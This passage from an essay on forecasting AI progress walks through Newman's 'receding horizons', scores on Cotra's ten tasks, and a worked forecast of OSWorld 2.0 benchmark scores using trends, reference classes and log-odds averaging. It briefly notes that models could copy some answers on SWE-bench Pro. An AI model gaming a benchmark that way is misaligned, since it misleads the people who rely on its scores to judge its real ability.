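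The assumption that AI would already be speeding up AI research mattered most to the forecast, but it has the least support in the grading. The forecasters have lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. A randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of that time. Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median doubling of their coding speed, but such self-reports had proved unreliable in the METR trial. Faster coding also speeds up research less when experiments have to wait for chips.

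### Gaps that appear late

Grading a scenario can reveal errors in its pace, but not gaps that nobody has encountered yet. In Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman called this problem "receding horizons". He argued that people can see the full scope of some problems only after solving part of them, so they keep discovering more work as they make progress.

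Newman's main example is driving. A car's makers can't send it out to learn about windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it won't cover enough miles to meet many fire crews until it can cope with rubbish. He knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Cancer researchers also discovered complications as they progressed. Drugs that worked for one patient failed for another, and researchers realised that cancer was many diseases.

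A commenter in *Comments on AI 2027* makes the same objection to benchmarks and gaps, saying that people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, so they keep finding more gaps after the original ones close. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal than RE-Bench is, though it concedes that chess also once looked like a test of general intelligence.

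A forecaster can put a rough number on the effect. Suppose each gap that closes has a probability *q* of revealing one new gap, which can reveal another in turn. A list of *n* gaps then grows on average to

*n*/(1 − *q*).

If closing each gap reveals an average of *q* new ones, four gaps become eight when *q* is 0.5. When *q* is 0.9, they become 40, and researchers uncover new gaps almost as fast as they close old ones. Nobody has measured *q* for AI, but a forecaster can estimate it by counting how many of the obstacles people discuss today were missing from the lists of three years ago. On Lifland's list, the entry for unlisted gaps makes up 13 per cent of the summed medians, which corresponds to a *q* of about 0.13 if new gaps are as large as old ones. The history of driverless cars suggests that this estimate is too low.

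Newman also warned against the opposite mistake. A job may not need all the abilities people associate with it, as chess didn't, so AI may learn it unexpectedly early. When he wrote, language models mostly did tasks that a new employee could attempt in the first five minutes, with no background and no revision. Since then, developers of agents and driverless taxis have made much of the progress they needed, even though both goals turned out to be further away than they had seemed.

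### Scoring AGI in ten parts

The best-known list for AGI comes from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 about 57 per cent. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott used this framework and thought ordinary research and engineering would supply most of the remaining points, with continual learning the most likely to need a breakthrough.

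The total score is a poor guide to when AI will reach a milestone that requires every ability, because that date depends on the slowest ability to arrive. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and a straight line through them reaches 100 early in 2029. But GPT-5 scored roughly zero for storing new long-term memories. A later model could get full marks for everything else, reach 90 per cent and still be unable to plan a wedding because it could not remember earlier decisions. Khoja and Hiscott's approach is better suited to forecasting because they consider how each gap might close. It gives a wide range of dates for the gap that may need a new idea.

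### Cotra's ten tasks

Forecasts about whole tasks can be used to check a list of missing abilities, because a task also requires abilities that nobody thought to list. Cotra's January 2026 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, which included the wedding, paired an easier task with a harder one in each of five areas. The table gives her probability that AI would manage each task by the end of the year, and how she scored the forecasts there as of 13 August, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

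| Area | Task at about 80% | Status | Task at about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
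| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as one of her favourites | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The clearest result was at the Olympiad, where several AI systems got perfect scores in July. In Pokémon, Claude Opus 4.7 took months and about 112,000 steps to finish one version of the game, and a month later Fable finished another in about 50 hours. In Slay the Spire 2, a card game, agents with specially built software won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs at a difficulty two levels higher.

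The mathematics paper is a small example of how a new obstacle can appear once an earlier one is overcome. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that software could verify, and Cotra at first counted the prediction as met. Writing became the obstacle only after the proofs worked, when readers objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mostly of the mathematics, so she judged the task done "in spirit".

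Cotra feels that AI already has every component it needs for the birthday party, but she has seen no documented case of an agent doing the whole job. An agent may be able to do it only with more preparation and expense than a child's party is worth. A forecaster could have crossed off every ability on a list and still been wrong about the party. For the wedding, Cotra expects poor reliability and judgement to be serious obstacles, and both are hard to test separately from the job.

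She estimates that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. The number of tasks completed is weaker evidence of faster progress. By 13 August, about 60 per cent of the forecast period had passed. If AI was equally likely to complete each task at any time in that period, her probabilities imply an expected total of 3.7 of the ten by then. It had completed three, or four with the mathematics paper. Her estimate therefore depends on her judgement of how far AI had progressed within each area. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the near-complete automation of AI research.

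Cotra also warns that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Such tasks are also the easiest to score, so they tend to displace others on any list, including lists of missing abilities. Such a list will have a separate entry for handling 500,000 lines of code, while noticing that the bride's mother is unhappy may be grouped under "other" or left out.

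## Combining the estimates in one forecast

OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark of 108 long jobs for AI agents to do on a computer desktop. It suits a worked forecast because agents finish some of the jobs but fail most. In one job, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the rules in a PDF, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, recover an employee's details from an old report and notice a new email that changes the claim. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., June 2026), which introduced the benchmark, estimates that the median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the jobs.

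The question is whether the best full-completion score will pass 80 per cent by the end of 2027. On 23 November 2026 no public table showed a score that high, so the forecast starts from that date and covers just over 13 months.

### The newest comparable score

OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but this score includes partial credit, so it doesn't show that 80 per cent is within easy reach. Jobs have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent earns credit for each one it passes. A full-completion score, which leaderboards call "binary", counts a job only if the agent passes every checkpoint.

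People easily confuse partial scores with full-completion scores. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, described an agent called Sai as having a 73 per cent success rate and inferred that it could handle roughly three-quarters of tasks without human help. According to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, Sai fully completed only 28.25 per cent of the tasks. Another system with a partial score of 73 per cent fully completed 33 per cent, so Astra's full-completion score is probably near a third.

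The highest full-completion score is 44.33 per cent, for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped to develop the benchmark. A second row for the same model, with the same effort and tool settings, shows 31.43 per cent, with no explanation for the difference. The organisers changed some tasks and grading in a release dated 8 August, so the rows may come from different releases.

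The higher score of 44.33 per cent is also odd because no whole number of completed jobs out of 108 produces it. Completing 47 gives 43.5 per cent and completing 48 gives 44.4. Completing 43 of 97 does give 44.33, so some jobs may have dropped out of the run, although an average over many runs could also produce the figure. If 11 jobs are missing and the agent would have failed them all, the score falls to 40 per cent.

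The tests also used different models as judge and simulated user. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge answers that software can't check and to play the user whom the agent may question. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the model under test, Qwen 3.7-Plus, for both roles. Model judges decide only about 12 per cent of the total credit, but one lenient judgement can cause a failed job to be counted as completed.

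The best current system may already score above 44 per cent. The leaderboard does not list Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. It also does not list Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google claims leads in computer use, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*.

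### What stops the agents

Yuan and colleagues read through the agents' runs and found that they could usually click, type and write code well enough. The agents mostly failed in five other ways:

- They missed information. In a purchasing job, a chat message changed the rules partway through, and agents carried on with the old ones.
- They acted too late. A pop-up kept moving, so an agent working from a screenshot clicked where the close button had been.
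- They didn't understand specialised work. One agent built a plausible computer model of a metal bracket with the wrong geometry.
- They didn't check the result, or noticed a mistake and left it.
- They forgot details that they had found hundreds of steps earlier.

Missed messages, forgotten details and unchecked results look like poor reliability. Every model spent less than 7 per cent of its effort on recovering from and fixing mistakes, so there is obvious room for improvement. The moving pop-up is partly a problem with the harness, which also paused for three seconds after each action. The bracket may require skills that the models haven't learned.

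A bigger budget alone didn't help every model. GPT-5.5 completed about 13 per cent of the jobs whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.8 did better but used about six times as many output tokens.

To score above 80 per cent, an agent must complete 87 of the 108 jobs, so it can fail up to 21. That could include all six jobs with continuously changing screens. But 30 jobs involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models, and an agent that failed all of those could score at most 72 per cent. To score above 80 per cent, an agent would also need to complete many of the longest jobs. In June, none of the models in the paper's comparison by length finished a job that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

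The partial scores show how far the unfinished jobs are from completion. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8 per cent of all credit and completed 20.6 per cent of the jobs, so on the jobs it failed it averaged

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 43 per cent of the credit.

The same calculation for Opus 5's higher row gives 60 per cent. The agent is getting closer, but its typical failure still involves much more than one forgotten attachment.

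Based on these causes, the forecaster estimates an 80 per cent chance that developers will get agents to keep track of a job and check their work well enough by the end of 2027, because every company selling agents needs this and better notes or a better harness may provide some of it. If they succeed, she estimates a 50 per cent chance that agents will also handle enough of the specialised and visual work. Multiplying the two gives a 40 per cent chance of both. Both inputs are judgements rather than measurements.

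### The trend so far

The best score has risen since June, but the forecaster has only about five months of data and two possible values for the latest point. The table shows the rise extrapolated in log-odds under three interpretations of the leaderboard.

| Reading | Score now | Gain in log-odds per month | Score at end of 2027 | Date of reaching 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The higher row is right and comparable with June | 44.3% | 0.22 | 94% | June 2027 |
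| The higher row is right, but the test became easier | 44.3% | 0.11 | 78% | January 2028 |
| Only the lower row is valid | 31.4% | 0.11 | 67% | June 2028 |

The middle reading assumes that Opus 5 would score 31 per cent on the June version and 44 per cent on a revised one. Its real improvement over Opus 4.8 would then be the rise to 31 per cent, although the best score on the version then in use would be 44 per cent.

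She considers the top two readings equally likely, at 40 per cent each, and gives the last one 20 per cent. If they are right, she puts the chance of passing 80 per cent in time at 90, 60 and 35 per cent respectively. The middle figure is above one half, even though the trend narrowly misses the deadline, because newer models have probably already passed 44 per cent. The result is

0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 67 per cent.

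### How long other hard benchmarks lasted

For a reference class, the forecaster can use benchmarks that were very hard for AI when they appeared. The table gives each benchmark's rise in score in log-odds per month and shows how long OSWorld 2.0 would take to reach 80 per cent at that pace. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert-level questions in many academic subjects.

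| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Months between | Gain in log-odds per month | Months to 80% from 44% | Months to 80% from 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | 84.6% | 9 | 0.58 | 3 | 4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 97.6% | 14 | 0.47 | 3 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 | 0.32 | 5 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% | 61.4% | about 20 | 0.12 | 14 | 19 |

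Some of these rises are imperfect measures of progress. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath between the two scores, cutting Tier 4, its hardest section, from 50 problems to 43. Models could copy some of the answers on SWE-bench Pro. Log-odds are also unreliable at very low scores.

The most similar benchmark is the first OSWorld. The best score on a revised version of it rose from 72.6 per cent at the end of 2025 to 90.2 per cent by August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). At that pace, OSWorld 2.0 would pass 80 per cent within 13 months from either starting score. The forecaster leaves out ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose even faster, because it comes from the same makers as ARC-AGI-2. Scores rose fast enough in four of her five cases. Laplace's rule, which adds one success and one failure to the count, gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71 per cent.

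That estimate is probably too high, because people write more about benchmarks that AI systems solve quickly. Snorkel AI reports top scores as percentages for 17 other benchmarks, and none is above 70 per cent. On MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets, the top score is 15.8 per cent. On SlopCode Bench, which tests whether programming agents can cope with changing requirements, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 32.1 per cent. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score 31.6 and 29.6 per cent, so progress there seems to have stalled for now.

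The Snorkel list is biased in the other direction. Organisers replace benchmarks that have become too easy, so a list of current ones contains mostly those that remain hard. The Snorkel list already includes three versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through typed commands. The page also gives no starting scores, so a low score may come from a test that is only weeks old. Scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, are fairly low but have not stalled. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports 53.9 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, against 41.4 per cent for Astra.

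The forecaster can't calculate the right correction from these lists. Adding three forgotten benchmarks whose scores rose too slowly would lower her estimate to (4 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 50 per cent. She settles on 60 per cent, between that figure and her original estimate.

### Averaging the log-odds

She now has 67 per cent from the trend, 60 per cent from the reference class and 40 per cent from the causes. To combine them, she converts each one to log-odds, as with benchmark scores, takes a weighted average *L*, and converts it back to a probability *p*:

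*p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*L*</sup>).

Averaging the log-odds of the estimates gives more weight to probabilities near 0 or 1 than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of 1 and 50 per cent is 25.5 per cent, while averaging the log-odds gives 9 per cent. Log-odds averaging takes more account of the difference between one chance in 100 and one in ten, but it also lets a single overconfident estimate dominate. An estimate of exactly zero would make the combined forecast zero, whatever the other estimates were.

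The forecaster gives the trend half the weight because the deadline is near and agents already complete between a third and a half of the jobs. The reference class gets 30 per cent. The causes get 20 per cent because judgements based on how hard a task looks have often been too pessimistic about AI. If the question were about an AI-planned wedding, she would move most of the trend's weight to the other two estimates, because there is no series of scores to extend. She would do the same for a deadline in 2040, because five months of data are weak evidence about the next 13 years.

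The three estimates have log-odds of 0.71, 0.41 and −0.41, so

*L* = 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.41 + 0.2 × (−0.41) = 0.40,

which converts to 60 per cent. An agent could also pass 80 per cent without anyone publishing a score that counts. She allows a 5 per cent chance of that and multiplies by 0.95, which gives a final forecast of 57 per cent.

| Weight on trend | Weight on reference class | Weight on causes | Combined | Final forecast |
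|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 57% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 56% | 53% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 64% | 61% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 49% | 46% |

Even large changes in the weights leave the final forecast between 46 and 61 per cent. The unexplained leaderboard rows matter more. If the higher score proves fully comparable with June's, the trend estimate rises to 90 per cent and the final forecast to 72 per cent. If only the lower score is valid, the trend estimate falls to 35 per cent and the final forecast to 41 per cent. Asking Snorkel AI about these rows might therefore improve the forecast more than adjusting the weights.

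Each of the three estimates relies partly on the same leaderboard, so she can't justify a forecast more extreme than their average. She could if they came from separate evidence and all pointed the same way.

### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

The forecaster should write down some possible observations now, with the forecast she would make after each, so that she can't later interpret the news to fit her view.

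| Observation | New forecast |
|---|---|
| Snorkel AI confirms that the 44% score is comparable with June's | 72% |
| Snorkel AI withdraws the 44% score | 41% |
| The best score reaches 60% by the end of March 2027 | about 75% |
| The best score is still below 50% at the end of June 2027 | about 25% |
| An audit finds that a quarter of the jobs have no valid solution, and nobody fixes them | below 5% |
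| Partial scores rise, but full completion doesn't | slightly lower than before |

The two dated score thresholds come from the trend table. A score of 60 per cent at the end of March would need to rise to 80 per cent by the deadline at 0.11 a month in log-odds, the slower of the two measured rates. A score of 50 per cent at the end of June would need to rise at 0.23 a month, slightly more than the faster rate.

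The forecaster should also watch for the first agents to complete jobs that take a person nearly three hours. If agents complete more jobs overall but still none of these, they are finishing the easier jobs and the trend may soon flatten.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the error of a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an agent passes 80 per cent in time, the 57 per cent forecast scores

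(0.57 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.18.

If none does, a forecast of 57 per cent scores 0.57<sup>2</sup>, or 0.32. Someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way, while someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The rule encourages honesty because forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe.

Suppose 57 per cent is exactly right for a long series of independent questions. The forecaster would beat someone who always said 50 per cent by an average of only 0.005 a question, and she would need about 800 questions for her lead to clearly exceed what luck could explain. AI questions are seldom independent, so she would need even more.

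### Writing a question that someone can settle

Two honest people could disagree about the answer to "Will AI pass 80 per cent on OSWorld 2.0?" because published scores differ and don't all come from the same tasks. Steel.dev gives the best full-completion score as 32.0 per cent, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, though its table also lists 41.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, from a run with modified tasks and grading. Snorkel AI lists Muse Spark at 39.25 per cent. Several companies have reported results on the "offline subset" of the August release instead of the whole benchmark.

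The source used to resolve a question also matters. Epoch AI charts full completion at 500 steps, which is the right measure, but takes its results from the official public leaderboard. On 3 September, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted that the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. A question that relied on the official leaderboard alone might resolve "no" because the leaderboard was out of date.

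A better version would be: "By 31 December 2027, will Snorkel AI or Epoch AI list a system that fully completes more than 80 per cent of the jobs in an official release of OSWorld 2.0, using at most 500 steps per job and unmodified grading?" The author should also say what happens if organisers remove faulty jobs or replace the benchmark. Counting any official release is simple, but a correction to the test could then settle the question without any improvement in AI. Counting only the June release avoids this, but developers may stop using it.

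Independently running all 108 jobs once with Opus 4.8 would cost around $7,800, at the paper's figure of about $72 per job, and a careful tester would want several runs. Forecasters will therefore often have to rely on a company's own result, so question writers should state whether that is enough.

The forecaster also has to wait more than a year to learn whether she was right, and by then she may have forgotten why she chose 57 per cent. She can get feedback sooner by adding questions with earlier deadlines, such as whether the best score will reach 60 per cent by the end of March 2027. If she records her trend, reference-class and cause estimates separately for each question, she can eventually compare how accurate the three methods were and weight them accordingly.
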